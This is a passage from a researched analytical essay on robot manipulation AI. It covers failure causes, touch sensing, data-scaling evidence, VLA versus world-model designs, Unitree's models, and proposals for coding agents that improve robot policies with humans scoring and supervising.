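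Studies that sort failures by cause find both language errors and errors at contact or placement. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 attempts at a test that combined two tasks in one instruction, and all 20 were language errors. In 12 attempts it did the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time, and in eight it went for the wrong target. The paper's own model usually interpreted the instruction correctly. Most of its remaining failures happened at contact or placement, although it sometimes skipped closing the box.

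*Failing Forward* (2026) examined 424 attempts from 150 failed runs and found that most were failed grasps. In 22.6% of the attempts the robot didn't try anything, and in 5.2% it handled the wrong object. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, failed for a more even mix of reasons. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) attributes about a third of the entry's failures to clumsy grasping or releasing. The next most common causes were doing steps in the wrong order and odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) also found that robots quite commonly did steps in the wrong order.

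These percentages depend on the task and on how researchers label a failure, so they don't give an overall figure for contact errors. But they suggest that contact errors become more prominent as a model's understanding improves. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that models differed widely in how often they misunderstood the scene or task, but even those that understood it well had unstable grasps or got stuck repeating a movement. Wang's diagnosis may therefore fit the next generation of robots better than the current one. It may also reflect what Unitree's engineers see every day, if they mostly test robots on a few objects that the model recognises easily.

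### Is touch what robots lack?

Brooks argued in September 2025 that humanoids won't become dexterous by learning from video because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. They can detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip before the eye can see it move.

He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table and takes about four times as long.

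Brooks argues that a touch sensor alone wouldn't be enough, because engineers would also need to know which signals to record. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after people had spent decades or centuries developing ways to store and transmit them. Speech software, for example, can start from frequency analysis that engineers developed for telephone networks. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

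The match experiment only partly supports him. With her fingertips numbed, the person took longer and needed more attempts, but she did light the match. She still had sensation in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, so a robot without any touch sensors might do considerably worse.

Wang also mentioned touch feedback, but he treats it as part of a mismatch that the industry will fix within a few years. Brooks thinks researchers still have to discover what to measure and what a robot should learn from it. He gives one promising example, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 cm from their own hand, and handles objects with the robot hand. Sensors in its fingers and palm record touch along with the movements. Brooks considers this a step beyond video but a long way from human dexterity. The most useful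 next experiment would be to train the same policy with and without the touch readings and compare how often each version drops things.

### Or do robots lack data?

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, ranks the shortage of data as the main obstacle. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such collection he knew of was tiny compared with the text and pictures used to train language models. He expects general-purpose robots once enough data exist, but does not say when that will be.

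Goldberg agrees with Wang about precision. He writes that an inaccuracy of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, which is one reason he distrusts simulations of handling. But for the near term he proposes a different solution, which is to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as calculating joint angles from geometry. Engineers can then test and repair each part separately. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, uses this approach. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels, but they still drop one a few times an hour and need a person to help. That error rate is acceptable in a warehouse if somebody is nearby and the parcels aren't fragile.

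Recording more demonstrations may not be enough on its own to fix the last few millimetres. Xu and colleagues note that the demonstrations limit how well a VLA model performs, and operators find precise tasks hard to demonstrate cleanly. A robot trained on a thousand hesitant attempts to insert a plug by remote control would mostly learn to hesitate. It may lack examples of its own mistakes and how to recover from them, as one would expect from the theory of compounding error.

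### What practice on real robots can fix

Reinforcement learning supplies those examples. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let robots practise particular jobs. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

A second network learned to estimate from the camera images how close the robot was to finishing. Its estimate falls when the robot drops a shirt and rises when it completes a fold. The method uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of each action:

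advantage = reward over the next N steps + estimate afterwards − estimate now

The final policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled as having a high or low advantage. During use, the robot receives the "high" label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This lets the developers train on failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the amount of work the robots did in a given time and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These long runs are more convincing than a short video, because a robot that only occasionally succeeded couldn't have kept going. But if a robot had failed one time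 in five, halving its failure rate would still leave it failing one time in ten.

Xu and colleagues tackled what they call "the last millimeter". They chose four jobs that can require millimetre or sub-millimetre precision: installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They gave a large VLA model some training on each job, then froze it and added a small network that adjusts the movements it proposes. Another small network estimates whether the adjusted movement will lead to success. The method penalises movements that stray far from the original proposal, so the robot refines a roughly correct action instead of searching from scratch.

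In one difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot did the hardest part of each of the four jobs up to three times faster. It did one part faster than an expert operating it remotely.

This is strong evidence that imprecise inputs and outputs were not the main obstacle. The robot had the same cameras and motors before and after, so they can't have limited it to 20%, and the rest of the problem was in what the policy had learned. The VLA model also had no touch sensor among its inputs, which counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. It may have had some indirect information about force, since a joint that stops short of its target is probably pushing against something. About one attempt in three still fails at 65%, and fixing those failures might require better sensors.

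Gao Jiyang of Galaxea, who claims 99.9% success from reinforcement learning on a fleet of robots, said the same method can improve the robots' precision from centimetres to millimetres, 吴 and colleagues report. His company sells such robots, and the claim came without test results, but it is consistent with the experiments.

Wang therefore has some reason to be confident that the industry can fix contact errors within a few years, at least for jobs that a robot has practised. But his 80% test doesn't allow for practice in each home. If a household wanted 50 chores done and each took three hours to practise, the robot would need 150 hours, with somebody there to mark its attempts. A company could do this once in its own laboratory if the skills then worked elsewhere. The laundry run in a new home is encouraging, but it covers only one chore. In the simulated trials described earlier, practice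 on a single task often made a robot worse with unfamiliar objects, a problem that more precise movement alone wouldn't solve.

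## Will more data or world models close the gap?

Practicing one job makes a robot better only at that job, so a company that wants a robot for any home needs something that improves its performance at every job. Wang has proposed two remedies, better models and more data, and has changed which one he puts first. In August 2025 he told the World Robot Conference that "the issue isn't data but models", in Geopolitechs' translation. He said robot makers worried too much about the quality of their data, while their model designs were neither unified nor advanced enough. A year later, at the same conference, he said a robot company has as much AI as it has data.

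Both statements can be true if the bottleneck changed between them. A network that is too small or badly designed stops improving however much data it gets, and a good network with little data has too little to learn from. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) soon stopped learning from new data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which larger models' performance was limited, and attributes this to having only about 50 demonstrations per task. With roughly ten times as much data, success rose with every increase in model size.

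In a recent interview, Wang said that model structure and the methods for data collection and training were all much clearer this year than before, according to 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026). The article is labelled as AI-generated from third-party data, so the wording may not be exact.

The newer position also suits Unitree commercially. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a promotional article, argues that anyone can copy a published model, but that collecting robot data takes many robots, which Unitree makes. Wang may still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to check the claim against experiments.

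### What each kind of data lacks

Wang named three sources of data in the keynote: video of people, material from the internet, and recordings from real robots.

Text and pictures from the internet can teach a model what a bottle looks like and that people keep milk in the fridge. But they contain almost nothing about how to move a hand, and robot developers have no ready-made source of that information, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out. In a direct test, *SWAM* (2026) trained a general video model on the robot's tasks without any other preparation, and the model never succeeded on a real robot.

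First-person video, usually from a camera on someone's head, comes closer. It is cheap and extremely varied. For *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia assembled 20,854 hours of it, mostly from ordinary homes, shops, schools and factories. The main part covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects. But video contains no motor commands, so software had to estimate the positions of 21 points on each hand and convert them into joint angles for a robot hand, much as engineers retarget a kung fu recording.

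Those estimates are noisy, and poor labels can waste the video. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared labels based on estimated hand motion with "latent actions", short codes that a network learns to describe what changed between two frames. Each model made 60 attempts on a real robot, 20 at each of three tasks. With hand-motion labels, success rose from 55% without human video to 75% with 3,000 hours of it, then fell back to 55% with 5,000. With the paper's own latent actions, success reached 85% at 5,000 hours. Chance could shift any of these figures by about ten points, which may exaggerate the fall, but it is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between the two models at 5,000 hours.

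Unlike the other sources, a recording from a real robot pairs the robot's own camera images with the commands that moved its joints. It is also the slowest kind of data to collect, because somebody has to operate the robot. An hour of operation yields less than an hour of usable data after engineers remove failed attempts and clean up the rest, according to 电科技's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026).

Some robot data is necessary because a robot's cameras, arms and fingers differ from a person's, and no human video shows how a particular robot arm responds to a command. But the amount can be small. After training on the human video, Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of people doing tabletop tasks in front of cameras arranged like the robot's, and only four hours of the robot doing the same tasks, or one hour of robot data for about every 5,000 hours of human video. The model then needed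 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task.

Generalist AI uses a kind of data that doesn't fit Wang's list. People wear pincers that resemble a robot's gripper and record their movements as they work. The company had 270,000 hours of these recordings by November 2025 and more than 500,000 by April 2026. Generalist AI says that its GEN-1 model was trained on no robot data during pretraining, the long first stage before training for particular tasks. The model then needed about one hour of robot data per task. This is good evidence that enormous collections of remote-control recordings aren't necessary, though the model still needed some robot data.

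### What more hours buy

Several groups have trained the same model on different amounts of data and measured how well it worked. Besides EgoScale and LAPT-Scale, the clearest results come from *WLA³* (2026), which used a mixture of sources, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which used first-person video.

| Work | Hours of data | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Average completion of delicate real-robot tasks | 0.30 to 0.71 |
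| *WLA³* | 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | Real-robot success after a change of position, lighting or background | 57.6%, 65.9% and 81.9% |
| *LAPT-Scale* | 0 to 5,000 | Real-robot success with latent actions | 55% to 85% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 10,000 | Success in familiar simulated scenes | 71.2% to 80.0% |

All four improved, but on different measures. Zheng and colleagues tested their robot on difficult finger tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Before each attempt, evaluators put the objects back in their intended places, guided by an image laid over the camera view. The result is therefore strong evidence that human video helps a robot learn difficult handling, but only weak evidence about unfamiliar rooms. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) adds that some of the gain may depend on the test robot's unusually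 human-like hand. However, a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands also benefited, and its success rate rose by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks the researchers tried.

The two studies that changed the surroundings bear more directly on Wang's complaint. Open-HumanWAM found larger gains in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. In another of its experiments, increasing the human video from 100 to 50,000 hours left the success rate in familiar scenes between 87.4% and 89.0%, but improved it much more in unfamiliar ones. SWAM reports a similar benefit in a difficult simulated test, where pretraining raised the success rate from about 35% to as much as 60%. So extra data may do little for a task the robot has already practised, but still reduce how much its success rate drops when the surroundings change.

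Measuring success rates takes a lot of work because someone has to watch a robot try. Researchers often track prediction error instead, which is how far the model's predicted next movement differs from the one a person made in a recording not used for training. Zheng and colleagues tested five dataset sizes and found that this error fell by almost the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor. *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo video. In *IronMind* (2026), the error fell by 0.058 for every tenfold increase in data between 250 and 10,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

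### Is a robot's AI proportional to its data?

Taken literally, "proportional" means that twice the data gives twice the ability. WLA³ comes closest to this. Its success rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points per thousand hours between 5,000 and 10,000 hours, and by 1.6 points per thousand after that, which is nearly a straight line. But the line has only three points, and it can't continue for long, because at that rate success would reach 100% at about 31,000 hours.

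The more usual finding is that each gain costs more than the last. Open-HumanWAM fits its results with

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

On familiar scenes, each tenfold increase in hours of data adds b, or about 4.4 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 hours takes 900 extra hours, and gaining the next 4.4 points takes another 9,000.

Generalist describes its own results with a power law:

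prediction error = (D꜀ / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to each group of tasks. To halve the error, a company has to multiply its data by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.3, a value assumed for illustration, each halving takes about ten times as much data. In November 2025 Generalist had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 a week. Halving the error would take another 2.43 million hours, or nearly five years at that pace. Halving it again would take a further 24.3 million hours, or about 47 years.

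Generalist said its data collection was accelerating, and if it collected ten times faster, the second halving would also take five years. The answer also depends heavily on α. A single halving would take about a thousand times the data if α were 0.1, but only twice as much if α were 1, the only value at which a power law resembles Wang's phrase. "More data, more AI" is a fair description of these experiments, but "proportional" greatly understates how much data the last improvements would need.

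Prediction error also doesn't measure how often a robot fails. A robot whose movements are on average 10% closer to a person's might drop half as many cups, or just as many. On servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, models without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1.

Generalist's dataset roughly doubled between the two models, while failures fell from 36% to 1%. With α at 0.3, doubling the data would lower the prediction error by only about 19%. The added data may have helped a little more than that, but Generalist also credits better pretraining, reinforcement learning, guidance from people and changes to how the model runs on the robot. So much of the improvement probably came from methods, which supports what Wang said in 2025.

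### More hours in one room, or more rooms?

The total number of hours also doesn't show where the data was collected. *Physical AI* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which people used handheld grippers to demonstrate single tasks. The trained policies' success with new places and objects roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. After a certain point, more demonstrations in a place already covered stopped helping. Guided by this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

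That beats Wang's 80%, but on two tasks rather than on whatever a householder might ask for. It also suggests that Unitree should train its meeting-room robot in many more rooms. Another thousand hours in the same room would probably make the robot better there, but an hour in each of a thousand rooms would help the next customer far more. Figure's trial in 30 homes is consistent with this, since its robots went from 8% to 56% when the company added its large and varied dataset of human behaviour.

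Generalist likewise says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the differences in its published comparison are small. Generalist pretrained models on eight datasets, and the best and worst differed by less than 5% in prediction error on each of three groups of tasks. Those differences could still matter on a real robot, for the reason given above, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

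However, more varied data probably won't eliminate the last few millimetres of error. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate problems. A robot trained on videos of people making tea in 10,000 kitchens could recognise every kettle but still lack the precision to pour from most of them without spilling.

A very large dataset does seem to make learning faster. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published the same month as Wang's keynote, gives figures for the model that swept up blocks with a banana. On ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time after a single short demonstration, with no further training. Ten small updates to the network, using five minutes of demonstrations, raised that to 83%. Generalist says it didn't design the model to learn this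 way, and that the ability appeared as pretraining went on.

The tasks were short, and at an 83% success rate per step, a robot would finish a five-step chore only about 39% of the time. Learning from a single demonstration could still be a more practical way to get robots into homes than the one Wang describes, because a robot that can learn by watching its owner open a jar once doesn't need to have seen every jar beforehand.

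### How a VLA model chooses a movement

Wang's other remedy was a better kind of model, and he has favoured world models since at least 2025. The difference from a VLA model lies in what the network works out before it moves. Zheng and colleagues' VLA model goes through these steps:

1. A vision-language network converts the camera image and the instruction into a set of numbers, φ.
2. A separate action network starts with a chunk of random movements.
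3. It adjusts the whole chunk several times, moving it a little closer to something a demonstrator might have done.
4. The robot carries out the finished chunk and takes a new picture.

Each adjustment in the third step follows the rule

new chunk = old chunk + δ × v(old chunk, t, φ, q)

Here δ is the size of the step, t is how far the process has gone, and q is the current state of the robot's joints. The function v, which the network learned in training, gives the direction in which to change a poor movement to improve it. If the picture shows a bottle on the left, v pushes the random movements towards the left. The model never has to produce a picture of the hand around the bottle.

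### How a world model chooses one

A model that predicts video can supply that picture. Developers call the combination a world-action model, and Nvidia's DreamZero is a well-known example. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) describes another, LingBot-VA, which generates short stretches of video and movement together:

1. The model compresses the latest camera images and adds them to a memory of what has happened so far.
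2. Starting from random noise, it generates a compressed version of the next moments of video, in which the hand might close around the bottle.
3. The action part works out which movements would lead from the present scene to the predicted one.
4. The robot makes those movements, and new camera images replace the predicted ones in the memory.

The last step matters because a forecast built on earlier forecasts would drift away from reality, much like the compounding errors of imitation learning.

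A world model can also help a robot choose between movements. The system proposes several, generates a video predicting the result of each, and picks the one whose video shows the best outcome. If a video shows the arm hitting a shelf, the system can reject that movement before the robot makes it.

World models are attractive mainly because their video part can learn from footage alone, whereas a VLA model needs a movement to go with every picture. *OpenWAM* trained its video predictor on 14,640 hours of footage of robots and people without any record of the movements. Only the action part needs such records, and in some tests *OpenWAM* adapted the video predictor to a new task and reused the action part unchanged.

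This advantage is shrinking. EgoScale trained a VLA model on human video by estimating the hand movements, and methods that use latent actions don't need those estimates. Wang's 2025 criticism that VLA models struggle with real-world data was reasonable at the time, but is harder to defend now that a VLA model has learned from 20,000 hours of video of everyday life.

### The price of predicting video

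Generating video takes a lot of computing power, most of it used on walls and tabletops that won't move. It also takes time, so if somebody nudges a bottle during the calculation, the forecast will show it in the wrong place. Wang acknowledged the heavy computing demand in 2025. He also said that a robot's size and battery limit it to about 100 watts of onboard computing at peak.

Developers have found several ways to cut the delay. One is to stop removing noise before the forecast is sharp, since a blurred one usually contains enough information to choose a movement. This fits Wang's remark that the pictures only have to be good enough to act on. Another is to calculate the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Some models predict video only during training, to learn how objects behave, and skip that step on the robot.

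*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* describes a model, WLA-0, in which the prediction is optional. WLA-0, which is unrelated to Unitree's similarly named model, takes 40 milliseconds per decision on an RTX 5090 graphics card, or 25 decisions a second, which is fast enough for most housework. But the card is rated at 575 watts, almost six times Wang's limit. In 2025 he proposed that robots use nearby servers instead, either in the factory or shared by a neighbourhood. That would work for either kind of model, provided the connection didn't drop during risky tasks such as carrying something hot.

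La-JEPA uses less computation by predicting a compact description of the coming scene instead of its pixels. On a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% for ImageWAM, a world-action model that uses about three times as many parameters.

### Do world models generalise better?

智东西 reports that Jim Fan, who helps lead Nvidia's robotics research, has declared that the VLA model is dead and that world-action models should replace it. He is also a project lead of EgoScale, which trained a VLA model and found that it kept improving with more data.

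Comparisons between the two are easy to get wrong because the models usually differ in size and training data. La-JEPA reduces the problem by comparing policies whose only robot data was the demonstrations of the test tasks. It led its nearest rival by only 0.3 percentage points. In a test closer to Wang's concern, the models trained in tidy simulated scenes and were tested in randomised ones. A mid-sized La-JEPA did better than all but four competitors, and those four had pretrained on robot data that included some of the test's variation. One of the four, 4D-WAM, is a world-action model, but earlier exposure to similar variation seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of model.

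Generalist AI rejects the choice between the two methods. It argues that developers should ask how much of each to use, and that both partly substitute for missing data. In its view, companies start with a language or video model because they don't have enough recordings of physical work to train a model from scratch. Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. The argument is convenient for a company with half a million hours of recordings, but it gives little help to one with 2,500. A company with the smaller collection ought to benefit from starting with a model that has already learned from video how cloth folds.

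A fair comparison would train a VLA model and a world-action model with the same data and computing budget, then test both in the same unfamiliar homes. For now, the evidence that varied data helps is considerably stronger than the evidence for either design.

### What Unitree has built

Unitree has tried both designs and then combined them. Its *UnifoLM-WMA-0*, released in September 2025, is a world model with two uses. It can predict what will happen next to help a policy choose a movement, or it can act as a simulator that takes robot movements from engineers and generates video of the result.

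Unitree's VLA model, *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, followed in January 2026. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and adds about 340 hours of robot data. One version controlled a G1 through 12 kinds of task. It also scored 98.7% on LIBERO, the benchmark whose test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model would work in unfamiliar rooms.

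On 10 September 2026, three weeks after the keynote, Unitree released UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, with six billion parameters and about 2,500 hours of robot data. The letters stand for world, language and action. 智东西 and 电科技 describe how it works:

1. In training, software compares the pictures before and after a movement and marks the regions that changed. When a robot folds a towel, these are the towel and the patch of table it uncovers.
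2. A second network compresses those regions into a short string of codes. The model learns to predict the codes from the current picture and the instruction, without generating the rest of the room.
3. Movements of the arms, hands and lower body become codes too, in three streams that share one clock.
4. A final network turns all this into smooth, continuous commands for the joints.

This is a sensible way to deal with the heavy computation that video requires, and it resembles what Wang asked for in 2025. It also lets one network control the fingers and legs together. In a demonstration, the robot puts a bottle in a rubbish bag, carries the bag to a pedal bin, presses the pedal with its foot and drops the bag in.

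Unitree compares the new system favourably with much larger models, but mainly on understanding pictures. The part that interprets scenes scored 82.0 on a test of where to place objects, while GPT-6 Astra scored 69.0. As 电科技 points out, such scores can't replace success rates on real tasks. Unitree also demonstrated all 64 tasks on its own G1, so it is unknown how well the model would transfer to another company's robot.

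A week before its hardware launch on 14 September, Unitree also showed a G1 sparring with a human boxer under the control of another world model, UnifoLM-X2-1.0. The robot blocked punches, stepped back from a kick and hit back without an operator. This demanding test of speed answers part of the worry about delay. But the ring was flat, the opponent's moves were fairly controlled, and the robot didn't have to pick anything up.

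凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026) repeats the company's description of WLA-1.0 as fully open-source. Four days after the release, the scene-understanding model, the main network's weights and some of the data were available, but Unitree still listed the code for further training and the base version of the complete model as forthcoming. Outside researchers will need both to test how the model performs in rooms that Unitree didn't choose.

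Between January and September, Unitree's robot data grew about sevenfold and the number of tasks it demonstrated grew about fivefold, from 12 to 64. That looks nearly proportional and may be the kind of progress Wang had in mind, but the model trained on these tasks, and his 80% test is about places it has never seen. The most promising part of the new dataset is therefore HIW-500, a collection Unitree built with the AI company Hugging Face and the BitRobot project. It contains more than 500 hours of people operating G1 robots by remote control in real homes, with furniture and clutter in the way.

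## Can AI agents improve robots by themselves?

People had to record all 500 hours of HIW-500, and engineers have to turn such recordings into a working policy. They write the training code, watch the robot fail, guess why and change something. Wang wants AI to take over most of this work. According to *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (陈, 2026), an edited transcript for the technology site Leiphone, he first presented the idea on 19 August 2026, at a lunch after Unitree's listing, and explained it at greater length in the next day's keynote.

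### The loop as Wang drew it

The self-evolution loop depends on a leading general-purpose language model. Unitree gives it rules, constraints, tools and some of its engineers' experience. The model then works as a coding agent, meaning that it writes and runs programs over many steps without a person directing each one. It goes through this cycle:

1. It searches the web for recent papers and good open-source code.
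2. It writes control code for the robot.
3. It tests the code in simulation, and trains a policy there if the task needs one.
4. It runs the result on a physical robot.
5. AI models and people score what the robot did.
6. The agent uses the scores to revise its code.

Wang kept people in the fifth step because they can easily tell a good result from a bad one. In October he described the loop again at a Unitree conference in Hangzhou, this time with the model scoring its own results, according to Xinhua's *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型* (2026). He may have been giving a shorter description. On the same day he said he expected AI to take over most of the planning and debugging, which would leave some of the work to engineers (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post). TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* went further than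 Wang with its claim that the robots would improve "without any input from human engineers".

Wang gives three reasons for building the loop. It should get better whenever the underlying language models do. It can use many more kinds of data than engineers can process by hand. And every robot that Unitree deploys should send back experience, so that skills accumulate.

The first reason is sound, but it applies equally to any competitor who pays for the same language model. Unitree's advantage would have to come from its robots and the data they collect.

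### Teaching a robot to open an unfamiliar drawer

Suppose Unitree wants a robot to open a kitchen drawer of a kind that it has never handled. The loop might divide the work like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds papers and code on handles and drawers | Choose the task and limit the robot's force and speed |
| Code | Writes a program that finds the handle, grips it and pulls in a straight line | Supply basic tools, such as software that outlines objects in a picture |
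| Simulation | Tries the program on drawers of different weight and stiffness | Check that the simulated drawers are realistic |
| Real robot | Runs the program and closes the drawer after each attempt | Install the drawer, stop the robot in an emergency and repair it |
| Score | Checks in the camera image whether the drawer is at least 30 cm open | Label some good and bad attempts to test the check |
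| Revision | Finds in the records that the gripper slipped, and changes the grip | Decide when the result is good enough to use |

The drawer must be closed before the robot can try again. If the robot pulls it off its rails, somebody has to put it back. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), which develops robot programs on real hardware, describes automating the checks and resets as a substantial part of the system.

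The agent may not train a neural network at all. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), the language model's weights stay fixed and only the software around it changes. The paper calls that software φ = (L, C, P), where L is the collection of tools the robot can use, C is their code and P is the guidance on when to use them. Each round works like this:

φₖ₊₁ = the agent's new version, if it passes validation; otherwise φₖ

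Improving the grip on the handle would change C, while adding a rule such as "if there is no handle, look for a groove under the front edge" would change P.

This kind of learning has practical advantages. An engineer can read the program and see why the robot pulled to the left. In *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), coding agents work only between runs, and the robot carries out the finished program with no model in control. That would avoid the 40-second waits that made GPT-6 Astra slow when it controlled a robot directly.

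### From writing scores to running experiments

Researchers built parts of this loop well before Wang proposed it. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote the reward function, the formula that scores a robot during reinforcement learning. A policy trained against that formula in simulation, and the model revised the formula using the training statistics. In DrEureka (2024), a language model also chose how much to vary conditions in the simulation, so that the policy would work on a real robot. But as Xiao, Xie and colleagues point out in *ENPIRE* (2026), all the revising took place in simulation. The real robot was used only at the end, and its failures weren't fed back to the model.

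Xiao and colleagues, including Goldberg and Fan, ran the loop on real robots at eight stations, each with a pair of robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. The agents read papers, changed the training code, ran trials and copied successful ideas from one another. They could write a program, train a policy from demonstrations, use reinforcement learning or combine these methods.

The headline result is a 99% success rate on delicate tasks, including putting pins into holes 4 mm wide and cutting the end off a zip tie. On the pin task, the agents reached 100% faster than a leading method in which people help the robot as it learns. More robots shortened the wait, though not in proportion:

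| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time, one against eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 against 16 hours |
| Inserting pins | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 against 5.3 hours |

These times are impressive for work that would usually take an engineer days. But the 99% success rate allows eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only about 40% of the time on each one would reach 99% overall. Xiao and colleagues stress that the attempts aren't independent, because the robot sees what went wrong and adjusts. They rightly argue that recovery is worth measuring, but a robot that needs six tries to plug in a cable is a worse product than one that needs only one.

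For the pins, the agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would do that in about 8% of 50-attempt blocks. If agents tested 20 such policies on one block each, at least one would have about an 80% chance of passing by luck. Freezing the winning version and testing it again would guard against this with little extra work.

People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They defined the tasks and assessed the agents' first versions of the safety limits, success checks and reset routines. For the success checks, they recorded a few minutes of good and bad attempts and set targets for accuracy and speed. Xiao and colleagues say the policy improvement that followed needed no human intervention, although their acknowledgements thank five people for operating the fleet. The paper doesn't give the total human hours, which a company would need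 to work out how much labour the loop saves.

In other projects, people keep a larger role. The coding agents in *RoboBuilder* (2026) design the robots themselves, but the researchers built every machine and judged every real-world test from video.

### Has Unitree's loop produced anything yet?

Unitree has published no success rates for the loop. In October the company was still calling "self-evolution V1.0" preliminary research. 邱 (2026) notes in *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天*, a 36Kr report on the Hangzhou speech, that Unitree has mainly disclosed the idea, and that its training efficiency, success rate and transfer of skills to new settings remain unproven. UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 came out after the keynote, but Unitree's account of it does not indicate that an AI agent developed it through the loop.

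At the Hangzhou conference, Wang described two experiments with GPT-6 Astra. In one, a robot painted a picture from a written prompt, changing colours and washing its brushes although no one had programmed those steps. In the other, a robot recognised a Go board and placed the stones accurately. Neither robot had been trained for its task. The experiments suggest that the language model could be a capable starting point for the loop, but they don't test whether the agent gets better from one round to the next.

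They evidently impressed Wang, though. According to 邱, he now expected a major breakthrough in physical AI in one to two years if progress was fast, and two to three if it was slow. In August, he had put the slow case at ten years. The two forecasts may not refer to quite the same event, since in October he treated the 80% mark as a longer-term goal. He also hoped Unitree's robots would be tidying rooms in ordinary homes by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

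He was less confident about manipulation. He said language models could now plan and navigate fairly well but still made mistakes when a robot had to handle objects, especially when it had to fit precise parts together.

### A drawer that opens only in simulation

A loop that relied on simulation alone would inherit the simulator's errors. *SimEX* (2026), in which a coding agent builds and calibrates robot skills by experiment, lists perception, geometry and contact as the things a simulator can't reproduce exactly, and handling a drawer involves all three.

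Take contact. Once a drawer is moving, roughly,

acceleration = (pull − friction) / mass

Suppose the agent chooses a pull of 20 newtons, about the force needed to lift a two-litre bottle of water. A 4 kg drawer with 5 newtons of friction opens quickly, accelerating at 3.75 metres per second squared. With 25 newtons of friction, it doesn't move at all. If every simulated drawer slid smoothly, the program may score 100% in simulation and still fail to open a stiff drawer in an old kitchen.

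Varying the friction in the simulation, as engineers do for dancing robots, would expose this fault. It wouldn't help with a drawer that jams when the robot pulls it off-centre, or one with a child lock, unless somebody had included those cases in the simulation.

The simulator can also make the task too easy by giving the program information that a real robot wouldn't have. *Embodied Turing Machines* points out that programs in EmbodiedSWE, another coding-agent system, read the simulator's true values. Such a program can know exactly where a handle is, while a real robot in a new kitchen has to locate the handle and often gets this wrong.

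In *ENPIRE*, all three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation. Two reached 95% success in about two hours and the third in about four. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues blame friction, robot movements and object movements that vary from trial to trial. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, all of which now have stronger successors, so newer agents might do better. But they would still need physical trials, because an agent can't deduce the friction of a particular table by reasoning alone.

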